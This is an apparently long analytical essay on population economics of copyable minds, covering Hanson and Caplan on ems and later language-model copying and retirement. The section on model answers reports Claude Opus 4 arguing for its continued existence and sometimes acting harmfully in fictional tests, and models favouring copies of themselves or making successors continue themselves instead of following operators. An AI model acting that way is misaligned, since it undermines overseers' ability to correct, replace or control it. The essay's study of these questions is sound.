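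Hanson wrote that wages would fall if there were "even a few" willing uploads, and a footnote defines "a few" as enough that they could not effectively conspire to keep wages high. The example has only one willing upload, so it does not strictly meet this condition.

If all the copies of that upload acted together, they would do better to stop copying when the wage was just under 65. Clients spend 100,000 however many lawyers there are, so extra lawyers would only use up more of that money on hardware. The family would take over the entire trade and leave the wage almost unchanged. The wage would fall to 15 only if the copies competed with each other, though a second family that needed 12 above hardware cost could force it down to 17 even if they didn't. That is presumably why Hanson's later formula refers to two productive ems competing for the same job. It is harder to say whether the copies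 in a large family would keep an agreement to limit copying with each other, let alone with rival families.

Two independent families might be enough to start a price war, but they could also agree to keep wages up. The more families there are, the more likely one is to undercut the others. The book's figure of 1,000 scanned humans is therefore a safer basis for the argument than the few extreme uploads in the 1994 paper.

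### Caplan's case for docile slaves

Bryan Caplan agreed that the Malthusian model might finally fit a world of copyable minds, but he disagreed with Hanson about who would be copied. Hanson's book describes ems who fall in love and practise religion. Caplan asked why employers would not instead choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who served without complaint. He thought the whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated", and he found no standard academic theory on that question. Hanson's 1994 essay gives this objection some support, since it describes investors searching for people with extreme and pliable values.

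Caplan's more serious objection is that nobody may ask the ems whether they are willing. Caplan (2016) argues that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and how the copies would live, and they could choose to enslave them. An owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death to find out how much they could do, then demand the same from all the others. Caplan points out that owners would not have to spend anything on frightening docile minds into compliance, so these minds would be the most profitable. Hanson first reported that Caplan expected every em to be a slave, but Caplan expected this only of a large majority.

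If Caplan is right, the upload's minimum income doesn't affect how many copies are made. Competing owners would make copies until a lawyer's work was worth only the cost of its hardware. In the example, 20,000 lawyers would each produce work worth 5, three times as many lawyers as under Hanson's argument. The population would grow even if none of them wanted to be copied. They would also be poorer, because nobody would have to pay them the 10 that made their lives worth living.

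Hanson first replied, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that such workers would not be the most productive. He wrote that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that in dozens of productivity studies he had found nothing to suggest that docile workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit. When workers cannot quit, he argued, terror can motivate even complex work, as it did for the scientists who built Stalin's nuclear bomb. He blamed the low output of Soviet and Nazi camps on their purpose, which was more to crush enemies than to produce anything.

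The nuclear scientists are only one case, but Caplan is right that studies of free workers cannot settle what would happen to captive ones. Hanson did read research on slavery and published a summary of it. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the summary's statements were wrong and others open to dispute.

McCluskey raised a practical difficulty in a comment on Caplan's post. Ems might run about a thousand times faster than their human owners. An owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. So the supervisors would have to be ems too, with a good deal of freedom.

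Hanson also doubted that slavery would be profitable. He told io9 that slavers had historically targeted workers whose free wages were high, since there is little to take from someone who earns barely enough to live on. In the example, enslaving a lawyer is worth up to 60 a year when the free wage is 65, but at most 10 when it is 15. This argument is good for the later stages of an em economy but much weaker for the beginning, when wages would still be high and, on Caplan's account, humans would be deciding how ems could live.

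Hanson's best answer about the beginning, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Few people would volunteer to become slaves. But the volunteers' expectations might be wrong, since the company that made them a promise could later sell the file or lose it to a thief.

### Bottlenecks and the purpose of all these ems

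Caplan's other main objection was to the speed of growth. Hanson's book uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate, because he expects zoning, regulation and scarce resources to get in the way. Hanson replied that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice in history.

But slower growth would not protect wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if production needs something scarce that investment cannot quickly supply, additional workers add less and less, and wages fall. If computers were scarce, there would be fewer minds, but they might be no richer. Suppose there were only enough computers for 3,000 contract lawyers. Clients would pay each lawyer about 33, but minds willing to do the work would bid against each other for computers, raising the rent on each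 from 5 to about 23. The typical lawyer would still be left with 10, and the computers' owners would get the rest.

A reader, Bill Woolsey, asked in comments on Caplan's posts what all these ems would be for, and why ems would want there to be so many. He doubted that Malthus's theory applied "in a world with birth control", and suggested that an economy devoted to housing as many ems as possible would be a massive market failure.

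Hanson replied below Caplan's post that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling for ems. The contract lawyer example better answers Woolsey's question about motive. The number of lawyers can grow without anyone in her trade wanting more lawyers in total. Lenders pay for copies because they expect to profit, and she lets them because she expects her copies to be glad to exist. Neither has much reason to consider how one more lawyer affects everyone else's wages.

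Woolsey also wondered why the humans in charge would let resources go into more and more uploads. In 1994 Hanson had suggested that they would profit from it. If people owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads, and enough of the uploads' wages went to repaying those loans, most people could stop working and still grow richer every year. People whose only asset was their ability to work would get none of this income, so they would have good reason to want the copying stopped.

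## A worked example: one mind in a million copies freely

A family willing to copy can bring down wages only once it has many copies, and such families might be very rare at first. Suppose one of a million copyable minds makes a copy whenever the copy could support itself, while the others hold back. The invented numbers below illustrate how long such a population could stay mostly restrained and what would change that.

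### From one in a million to half the population

Let the number of willing minds, *W*, grow at a continuous rate of *g*₁ a year, and the number of restrained minds, *R*, at *g*₂. After *t* years,

*W*/*R* = (*W*₀/*R*₀) × exp((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*)

where *W*₀ and *R*₀ are the starting numbers. Willing minds make up half the population when this ratio reaches 1. From one in a million, that takes ln(1,000,000)/(*g*₁ − *g*₂) years, or about 13.8 divided by the gap between the growth rates.

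If hardware is cheap and plentiful, willing minds might double every month and restrained minds every year. Their continuous growth rates would then be 8.3 and 0.7 per year, a gap of 7.6, and the willing minds would reach half the population in about 1.8 years.

| Time | Willing minds | Restrained minds | Willing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 64 | 1.4 million | 0.005% |
| 1 year | 4,096 | 2 million | 0.2% |
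| 18 months | 262,000 | 2.8 million | 8.5% |
| 22 months | 4.2 million | 3.6 million | 54% |
| 2 years | 16.8 million | 4 million | 81% |

The restrained minds in this example are restrained only compared with the willing ones, because they still double every year, which no human population has ever done. If the restrained minds made no copies at all, the willing minds would reach half the population only about two months sooner.

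Growth would be much slower if minds had to pay for copies out of their savings. Suppose a copy costs ten units of income, and a willing mind sets aside three units a year for copying while a restrained one sets aside one. The willing group then grows at 30 percent a year and the restrained group at 10 percent, so the willing minds catch up after about 69 years, when each group has roughly a billion minds. For the first 46 years, the willing minds are less than 1 percent of the population, so it would be hard to foresee the change from a census.

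Making willing minds much rarer at the start would delay the takeover surprisingly little. If one mind in a billion were willing, rather than one in a million, the slow takeover would take 104 years instead of 69. Halving the gap between the growth rates would delay it more, to 138 years.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses the same mathematics for groups of people with different values. A group that starts at 1 percent of the population and grows 50 percentage points a year faster than the rest reaches 10 percent within five years and 60 percent within ten. Crawford then adds a third group, which starts at 0.2 percent and grows faster still. The group that started at 1 percent now rises to just over 20 percent, then shrinks as the third group overtakes it. The first willing family to become common might also be overtaken by a more willing one.

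The slow takeover also requires the population to grow enormously. If hardware ran out at ten million minds, the population would hit that limit after 23 years, when only about one mind in 10,000 was willing. After that, willing minds could multiply only by getting hardware from restrained ones, and owners could keep willing minds a tiny minority by refusing to sell or rent. In the fast case, willing minds would already be the majority when the population reached ten million, so the limit would come too late to prevent the takeover.

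### Originals that outlive their copies

These figures assume that every copy of a willing mind is also willing. A copy starts with its original's preferences, but it might become unwilling once it has to live on less. Suppose that each willing mind makes one lasting copy per round, and let *p* be retention, the share of those copies that stay willing. The original keeps running and stays willing, so one willing mind becomes, on average, 1 + *p* willing minds. Even if nine copies in ten are restrained, the willing group grows by 10 percent a round.

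A human group with large families has a harder time because parents die, so it grows only if retention times the number of daughters exceeds 1. One rule covers both cases. If a fraction *s* of willing minds survive each round and stay willing, and each makes *F* copies, the group grows when

*s* + *pF* > 1

*s* is 0 for successive human generations and 1 for ageless minds that never change their disposition. Willing copiers would therefore have an advantage over the Amish even if copying passed on values no more reliably than upbringing does.

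Minds that live for a long time may also change their own disposition. If a share *d* of all willing minds, old and new, become restrained at the end of each round, the group grows only if

(1 − *d*)(1 + *p*) > 1

At 90 percent retention, the group that copies freely keeps growing unless more than 47 percent of its members give up copying in every round. At 10 percent retention, it stops growing if just over 9 percent give up copying in every round.

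The willing group can grow and still remain a minority, because some of its copies turn out restrained and join the restrained group, which is growing too. With retention *p* and no later changes of mind, the willing share of the population settles at (*pg*₁ − *g*₂)/(*g*₁ − *g*₂), or at zero if that value is negative. The table applies this formula to the slow case, with growth rates of 30 and 10 percent.

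| Retention | Willing share in the long run | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 69 |
| 90% | 85% | 82 |
| 80% | 70% | 103 |
| 70% | 55% | 141 |
| 50% | 25% | never |
| 30% | 0% | never |

In the last row, the willing minds still grow in number by 9 percent a year, but the restrained minds grow by 10 percent. The willing minds need retention above two-thirds to become a majority, which is less than the Amish achieve but far more than the group needs just to grow.

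Retention might rise over time, since the families that keep the most members willing to copy themselves grow fastest. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) observed a similar rise among tiny language models. Each model reproduced by writing out a program, sometimes with errors, that then trained the next model, and a hundred of them competed for a fixed amount of computing. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies of their parent rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. These models had no preferences about copying, so the experiment is evidence only about how accurately copies inherit traits in general.

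### Selection of preferences and heritable growth rates

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) modelled this kind of selection in an economy where the population depends on what people prefer. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. Hanson relied on this paper when he wrote about uploads in 1994 and argued that inherited values should evolve towards maximum growth.

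Selection in this model favors people who save as if they cared about future generations as much as their own, so they do not spend everything on offspring at once. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, points out that people in rich Western countries save much less than this, so either selection is still under way or the model leaves something out. Hansson and Stuart also concluded that harsh environments select for smaller populations with more capital per person. Even if copyable minds reached the largest population their environment could sustain, then, each would not necessarily have almost nothing.

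The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for assuming that people have similar preferences. According to Collins, Hansson and Stuart thought this assumption reasonable for a homogeneous population from one environment, but less so for a mixed population such as that of the United States. The first copyable minds would probably be mixed too. Given enough time, selection would bring them to the equilibrium, and the takeover times above give an idea of how long that might take.

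Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, studied what happens before everyone in a population is alike. They were trying to explain why people enjoy lotteries with a small chance of a large prize, but one of their examples fits ageless minds well. In it, nobody dies, and each individual has a 10 percent chance of reproducing at 5 percent a year and a 90 percent chance of not reproducing. If offspring draw their own rates, the population grows at the average rate of 0.5 percent a year.

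If offspring instead inherit their parent's rate, the population grows faster, because those who reproduce pass on the tendency to do so. Individuals still occasionally draw a new rate. Heller and Robson prove that growth always exceeds the highest rate minus the rate of redrawing. If 1 percent of individuals redraw each year, their formula gives growth of 4.1 percent. About 82 percent of the population then have the high rate at any time, although only one draw in ten produces it.

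When almost every redraw leads to restraint, the same formula gives a willing share of about

1 − λ/(*g*₁ − *g*₂)

where λ is the share of minds that redraw each year. In the slow case, if 5 percent of minds reconsider each year and nearly all settle on restraint, willing minds still end up as 75 percent of the population. If 20 percent or more reconsider, they remain a negligible share.

### Minds that are all alike

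Selection acts on differences, and exact copying doesn't create any. Hintze argues that a language model that makes exact copies of its own file reproduces but does not evolve. Similarly, Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of research on which firms and investors survive, that competition cannot select a profit-maximizing firm if no firm maximizes profits.

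In the example, minds already differ in their willingness to copy themselves, and exact copying preserves that difference. The objection works only if no mind is willing at the start. Suppose one person in a million would be willing, and firms scan 1,000 people at random. The chance that they scan at least one willing person is about one in a thousand. If one person in a thousand would be willing, the chance is 63 percent. Lenders looking for willing minds would improve these odds.

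Minds willing to copy freely could also appear later, because minds change as they age. If each restrained mind has a one-in-a-million chance each year of becoming willing, a population of a million will produce one such mind a year on average.

Copyable minds might be able to prevent such changes. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that error correction could preserve the values of artificial minds, and that it might be possible to reset a mind whose goals had drifted. A community that began without willing copiers and regularly reset every member might stay restrained for a very long time. But a single member that skipped its resets could start a family of willing copiers, which could use the same methods to keep its descendants willing.

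### Talking minds out of copying

Restraint could also spread by imitation, as small families did among humans. Suppose that minds meet at random, and that a willing mind gives up copying at a rate of *b* a year multiplied by the share of restrained minds around it. The willing share *x* then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*g*₁ − *g*₂ − *b*)

Restraint wins if *b* is larger than the gap in growth rates, and copying wins if it is smaller. In the slow case, restraint wins if willing minds give up copying at a rate of more than 20 percent a year when nearly everyone around them is restrained. Human customs have sometimes changed that quickly. In the fast case, the average willing mind would have to give up copying within about seven weeks, but a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as about 130 years. Factories would limit how fast it could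 copy itself but not how fast it could argue, so high speed might help persuasion more than copying.

Some minds would be harder to persuade than others, though. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that appeals to conscience could not control human population. *Tragedy Of The Commons VI* (2009) summarizes his reasoning as follows: some people respond to such appeals more than others, those who ignore them produce more of the next generation, and the difference grows with each generation. If an appeal stopped 99 of every 100 minds willing to copy freely, and the remaining one could never be persuaded, it would delay the takeover by 23 years in the slow case and about seven months in the fast one.

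Hanson reasons similarly. In 1994 he wrote that if people can inherit their openness to other people's values, it is hard to see how persuasion could hold off selection in the long term. In *On Evolved Values* (2021) he added that a habit can spread for a while because of what its supporters do, but will eventually decline if those supporters reproduce less than their rivals.

The human evidence so far favors persuasion. Birth rates have fallen for more than two centuries, mostly without coercion, despite Hardin's argument that selection would defeat voluntary restraint. But selection among humans takes generations, and the children of people who resist a new custom still grow up in a society that has adopted it, whereas new copies might hear mostly from their own family.

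### Copiers that are too shy or too eager

In Hanson's view, selection favours minds that get the highest long-term return on everything they invest in, including copies, new skills and leisure. Minds that are too reluctant to copy themselves end up with a smaller share of both the population and the wealth. Those that "go wild in copying" because they like having many copies gain numbers at first, but their share of both later falls.

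Suppose a family can invest part of its wealth each year in copies that try a new trade. In half of the years the copies earn back three times what they cost, and in the other half the family loses the money it invested. The table shows what happens to a family that has as many good years as bad ones.

| Share of wealth invested each year | Typical change in wealth per year | Wealth after 50 years, starting from 1 |
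|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.2% | 3 |
| 25% | +6.1% | 19 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | −28% | less than a ten-millionth |

Averaged over all possible runs of luck, the family that invests 80 percent gains 40 percent a year, but this average comes from a few very lucky families. One in 32 has five good years in a row and becomes more than a hundred times richer. The most conspicuous families in the early years would therefore be reckless ones, nearly all of which would later be ruined.

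A quarter is also the share that the Kelly rule recommends to gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible. Blume and Easley describe a similar result for asset markets, where a trader who saves at least as much as anyone else and bets according to the true odds eventually owns everything. They also cite Dutta and Radner, who found that firms that maximize expected profit do not have the best chance of survival. Such firms keep too little money in reserve, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts them.

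Copy families have another reason to be cautious, because their members have the same skills and can all fail at once. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 individuals divided among 300 dynasties, with a single changing birth rate for all members of each dynasty. When individuals rarely moved between dynasties, one or two dynasties came to hold most of the population. Those dynasties eventually had bad luck, and the whole population died out. When individuals moved more often, the population grew as the theory predicted. A family of contract lawyers might similarly last longer if some of its members learned another trade.

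A mind that copies itself recklessly can do great damage before it fails. In an earlier version of Hintze's experiment, the computer chose parents by how quickly they copied themselves, whether or not their offspring worked. One mutant copied very quickly because it had almost stopped training its offspring. In the seventeenth generation it filled 99 of the 100 parent places, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Lenders who paid for fast growth without checking whether the new copies could earn a living would make the same mistake.

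Even if reckless copiers went broke, the restrained ones would still be overtaken, because a family that invests 25 percent outgrows one that invests 5 percent. Overtaking them would take much longer, however. If the family investing 25 percent started with a millionth of the wealth, it would need about 375 years to own half.

### Patient minds with other aims

A mind might also copy itself quickly without valuing copies. A mind that wants only to build a great library might work out that a family of a billion could build a far better one in a century than it could build alone today, so it copies itself at 30 percent a year until then. If all the restrained minds reason this way, the mind that simply likes having copies stays at one in a million, because selection acts on what minds do and both motives lead to the same behavior.

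Crawford examines the hopeful argument that people who care most about the future will therefore shape it, and objects that some of them may be fanatics. Nobody can predict which patient group would grow fastest, but the answer makes little difference to population growth. The library builders keep their share only by giving up restraint, at least for now.

They might return to it later, but doing so too early would shrink their share of the population. Suppose library builders and willing copiers each make up half the population, and the builders stop copying ten years before the others do. The others grow about twentyfold, and the builders' share falls to about 5 percent. It would be safer to wait until all the hardware was in use and nobody could grow any further. The builders could then agree to shut down some of their copies and give the rest more to live on. This would be a kind of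 demographic transition, but it would come after the population explosion instead of preventing it.

Hanson doubts that other aims would last. In *On Evolved Values* he predicts that our distant descendants will directly value having descendants, because that aim is easier to apply in unfamiliar surroundings than a mix of older desires. He does not estimate the size of this advantage. If it raised annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, minds with the direct aim would need almost 14,000 years to grow from one in a million to half the population.

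### Half the minds and half the wealth

The takeover times are based on the number of minds, but a group's power also depends on its wealth. Suppose two families each own a million units of wealth. One family is a single mind, and the other is 10,000 minds with 100 units each. If both earn the same return and save the same share of it, each will always own half of their combined wealth, despite the difference in numbers.

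Hanson expected shy copiers to lose wealth too, since a mind that refuses to copy while copies are highly profitable gives up its best investment. If copying returns 30 percent a year and everything else returns 10 percent, a mind that refuses for ten years ends up with about a seventh of the wealth it could have had. But the mind could avoid much of this loss by lending to willing copiers. Once competition lowered the return on copying to that of other investments, it would lose nothing more by refusing.

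The research that Blume and Easley survey suggests that restrained minds could stay rich if they saved as much as others and judged investments equally well. The clearest results assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Without complete markets, overconfident investors can bid up prices so far that sensible investors choose to save less and may then gradually lose their share of wealth.

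Keeping wealth also depends on others respecting the owner's claim to it. Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering even though early farmers were worse fed and suffered more disease. Farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. A few rich, restrained minds among billions of poor copies would keep most of their wealth only as long as the copies let them.

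## Language models, whose copies are ordered by their operators

Unlike the minds in the worked example, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot choose whether to copy themselves. They are the only software now copied on a large scale that some people think may be, or may become, a mind. People disagree about whether these models are conscious, but either way the number of copies depends on how much their work is worth to whoever runs them.

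A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. An operator loads the weights onto many computers, and each conversation or task runs as a separate session. Two sessions share everything the model learned in training, but information from one reaches the other only if somebody passes it on. A session is therefore much like one of Hanson's task copies, which start fully trained, do one job and end.

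### A search with 949 sessions

In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had searched a huge biological database "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) describes the search. The scientists gave Claude one brief, to look for new systems built around an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent (a session that can use tools and take many steps by itself) planned and did the work while another reviewed it. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 sessions, which produced 19 reports for people to read.

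Nobody at Anthropic individually chose to start each of those sessions. Agents opened new tasks, and each task needed a pair of agents, so they presumably started many of the later sessions themselves. But an agent gained nothing by opening a task, and people had set the goal and supplied the computers. Anthropic had the same model after the search as before it, so the copying rate, which counts only lasting copies, was zero.

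### When an operator runs another copy

An operator gains from running another session whenever the work is worth more than the computing costs. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 to do a programming job that takes a person an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 possible jobs a day for a language model, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each costs $5 to run. The firm runs the 950 jobs worth more than $5. The most valuable of these earns a profit of about $95 and the least valuable almost nothing, and the model receives none of the profit.

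Shulman and Bostrom describe the result for a whole economy, in which manufacturers keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, and the number of minds grows until one more earns only what it costs to run. Unlike Hanson's willing lawyer, a language model has no minimum income, so nothing would stop the copying before that point. Caplan expected the same for ems without rights.

The growth is easiest to see inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people did until June 2026, but by mid-August were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, up from about $150 in early summer. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) guesses that researchers had been given a better model, later released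 as GPT-6 Astra. If so, demand rose because the model was more useful, although spending may also have risen partly because each session cost more.

The total number of copies is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from converting text into work. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a person's thinking in a working day amounts to about 240,000 tokens, OpenAI's output matched that of 80 million people. An estimate based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for programming tasks of known length gives 2.4 to 24 million people instead. At the same rates, the 215.6 million tokens in Anthropic's search equal about 900 days of human work by the first method and 27 to 270 days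 by the second.

### A ceiling set by buyers

The explanations for falling human birth rates all concern the parents. Some are based on the cost of raising children, and others on changes in what parents admire. Today's language models have no income and do not decide how many copies of them run, so they cannot undergo a demographic transition driven by their own wealth and wishes.

The number of copies could still level off if buyers ran out of uses for them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand to limit their number more than computing power does. He counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though he thinks a 95 percent interval would span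 several orders of magnitude.

In Shiller's median case, most of these systems are virtual friends, personal assistants and characters in games, so their number would depend on the size of the human population. If each person wanted three companions and the human population began to shrink, the number of companions would shrink too. Low human birth rates would then limit the digital population by reducing the number of customers. Software that does office work or takes part in simulations doesn't depend on human numbers in this way, and Shiller thinks it could push the total far higher in less likely scenarios.

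Human customs, rather than the models' own, could also hold numbers down. Shiller thinks a great deal depends on whether people feel comfortable with software that resembles a person. If people came to see having an artificial friend as shameful, there would be fewer artificial friends, regardless of what those friends preferred.

### Replacement by newer models

Selection among language models happens when buyers switch to whichever model does the most for the money and developers then withdraw the old one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator can immediately replace a deleted mind with a complete mind of the newest edition, while people need nine months to produce a baby. They foresee huge numbers of minds that are mature from the start and could run for a very long time, but last only briefly unless someone subsidizes them.

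Developers already retire models to save money. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so its retired models are closer to stored uploads than to deleted ones.

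Claude Opus 3 fared better. Anthropic retired it in January 2026, less than two years after its release, but kept it running for paying customers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives as one reason that many users and researchers were fond of the model's character. Buyers can evidently select for a model's character as well as for cheap work.

A model reluctant to run in many copies would be at a disadvantage under this kind of selection, because other models can use the hardware it doesn't. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing they received for one type of training and experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models received about 85 percent of the computing Astra had lost. A model that often objected to running in many copies would probably lose computing to other models in the same way, or its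 developer would train the objection out of the next version. All models could be willing to run in many copies within a few product releases, far sooner than if the willing ones had to outgrow the others.

### What models answer when asked about copies

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, asked five open-weight models about copying. In one scenario, someone proposes to make a complete copy of the model and run it where other systems already do all the work, so the copy would be useless. The models approved 15 percent of the time, but they never approved a useless copy of an unrelated model.

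Hao and Ho then trained each model on 1,200 short answers to questions about what the word "I" refers to. Four versions learned, respectively, that they were their weights, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. The answers contained no wishes or judgments about whether copies were good. All four versions still became more willing to approve a useless copy of themselves, and did so 42 to 53 percent of the time. A fifth version, which learned that it was only the current session, approved 24 percent of the time.

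Training seems to have made the models more willing to approve copying in general, which explains much of this increase, and a little more partial to copies of themselves. The versions that learned they were their weights also approved 29 percent of useless copies of an unrelated model, up from zero. The gap between their approval rates for these copies and for their own widened only from 15 percentage points to 24.

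Training had a clearer effect on how the models regarded an existing double. Before training, they accepted that an identical model running elsewhere was the same self in fewer than 1 percent of answers. Afterwards, the versions that identified with their weights accepted this in 70 percent of answers. These versions agreed to be shut down and replaced by the double in 74 percent of answers, and to be replaced by an unrelated model in 18 percent.

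Anthropic asks its models directly about their retirement. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral. Opus 3 said it was "at peace with my own retirement" and hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement did not share its values. When the test left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes acted harmfully. Anthropic records its models' preferences but has not promised to act on them in every case.

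Some developers now check such answers against other evidence. For its 2026 welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined interviews with tests of which tasks the model preferred and measurements of internal activity linked to emotions. It also brought in a clinical psychiatrist and an outside group, Eleos AI Research. A summary of the assessment, *Section 5*, reports that this model's answers were less formulaic than earlier models' and harder to sway, and that its stated preferences correlated with the internal measurements. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue, 2025) similarly found that models' stated preferences often matched their choices in a virtual environment. But rewording the questions changed some answers, and the study does not settle whether it measured welfare at all.

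Checks like these can show that a model is consistent, but not that its preferences would be the same if its developer had trained it differently. Hao and Ho's results suggest that they might not be. Anthropic openly regards training models to feel better about replacement as part of the solution. Opus 3's calm is therefore poor evidence that models in general do not mind being retired.

The answers may be a better guide to behaviour, since a preference that comes from training can still affect what a model does. But they are weak evidence about copying, because Hao and Ho's models chose between options in imagined situations and none had a way to make a copy.

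### How fast experts expect the numbers to grow

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others in early 2025 about digital minds, meaning computers capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that a digital mind would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Assuming that the first would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, respondents then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of various numbers of humans.

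| Humans matched | Median estimate | Average, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

Going from a billion to a trillion in five years would mean doubling every six months. The averages are much longer because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. Caviola and Saad also warn that the survey probably overrepresented people who find digital minds likely or important.

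Most of the reasons respondents gave for fast growth do not require the minds to want copies. They expected companies to be the main producers, to have customers waiting, and to have hardware left over from training that could run many copies at once. Some mentioned that digital minds might have their own drive to replicate, and one respondent predicted runaway growth if anyone allowed them to act on it. Respondents who expected slower growth pointed to weak demand, government limits and diminishing returns from each additional mind.

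### If models could own property and refuse

If the law let language models keep their earnings and decide how many copies of themselves to run, the questions about uploads would apply to them too. But the law would first have to settle who owned the earnings, because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the same one.

If all of Claude's sessions counted as one owner, running 949 of them would be more like working longer hours than like having 949 children. The owner would stop adding sessions once another would lower its total income, as a copy family does when its members act together. If each session owned its earnings, sessions would compete for work, and the wage would fall towards the cost of computing. Even a single owner could do little about rival models, or about strangers running its weights if those were already public.

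Models might also influence their successors' wishes. In another of Hao and Ho's scenarios, a model sets up a more capable successor on an operator's instructions. Before the extra training, the models made the successor follow the operator in 96 percent of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent. If real systems had that power and used it this way, a disposition to copy could pass from one generation of models to the next without any developer choosing it.

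For now, developers decide whether a model is copied, and giving models a legal right to refuse would not by itself change that. A company that wanted as many copies as possible could train a model to welcome copying before the right took effect. The company would then still get its copies, even though the model was free to refuse.

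## Proposed limits: who pays for a copy and who may forbid one

A legal right to refuse copying would protect minds that do not want copies, but it would not limit those that do. A society worried about how many copies those minds make could change who pays for new copies, tax copying, or forbid it. Somebody would have to enforce each of these limits, and some would have to hold everywhere and forever.

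### The common pool and the maker's purse

*Superintelligence 17*, another set of notes from the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarizes his answer to where a newly created mind would get its resources. If newcomers draw on a common pool, the population will probably grow until resources run short, because selection favours whoever reproduces most. A society can avoid this by making newcomers live on what their makers give them.

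Suppose 100 families, each consisting of one mind, share a total income of 100 units a year, and one family grows to 101 members by copying.

| | Common pool | Makers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 restrained minds | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each member of the growing family | 0.5 | about 0.01 |
| The growing family as a whole | 50.5 | 1 |
| Average income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median income | 0.5 | about 0.01 |

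Under the common pool, a family's first copy raises its income from 1 unit to 1.98 and lowers the income of each other mind by only about 0.01. This gives families a reason to copy themselves even if they don't otherwise want copies. If makers pay, copying doesn't change the total income of the growing family or of the other 99 minds.

Suppose that running a mind costs 0.005 units a year. With a common pool, copying can continue until there are 20,000 minds, all at subsistence, including the 99 that never made a copy. If makers pay for their copies, the family must stop at 200 members and the other 99 minds stay rich. But two-thirds of all minds then live at subsistence, so the typical mind is poor under either rule.

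A basic income is one kind of common pool. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warned that a programme that guaranteed uploads a minimum income and let them copy freely would soon go bankrupt, even in an economy that grew spectacularly. Suppose a million minds live on a fund that grows by 45 percent a year, the rate in Hanson's cautious model of a machine economy. One of them doubles its family every month, and the rest make no copies. The payment to each mind rises by 54 percent over the first fifteen months. By the end of the second year, the family has nearly 17 million members, and the payment has fallen to 12 percent of its starting value.

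Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans who depended on the same scheme would do especially badly. An equal payment would be too small to keep a human alive. If officials instead spent the money where it did the most good, they would buy a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

Requiring whoever makes a copy to pay for it avoids this problem, but only if the rule is enforced when a copy runs out of money. Courts would have to let a mind shut down while its neighbours had plenty. If they made the neighbours support it instead, copies would again draw on a common pool. Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that ems could accept such terms before they make a copy, including the condition that the copy's life ends when it can no longer pay. The copy might still change its mind when the money runs out.

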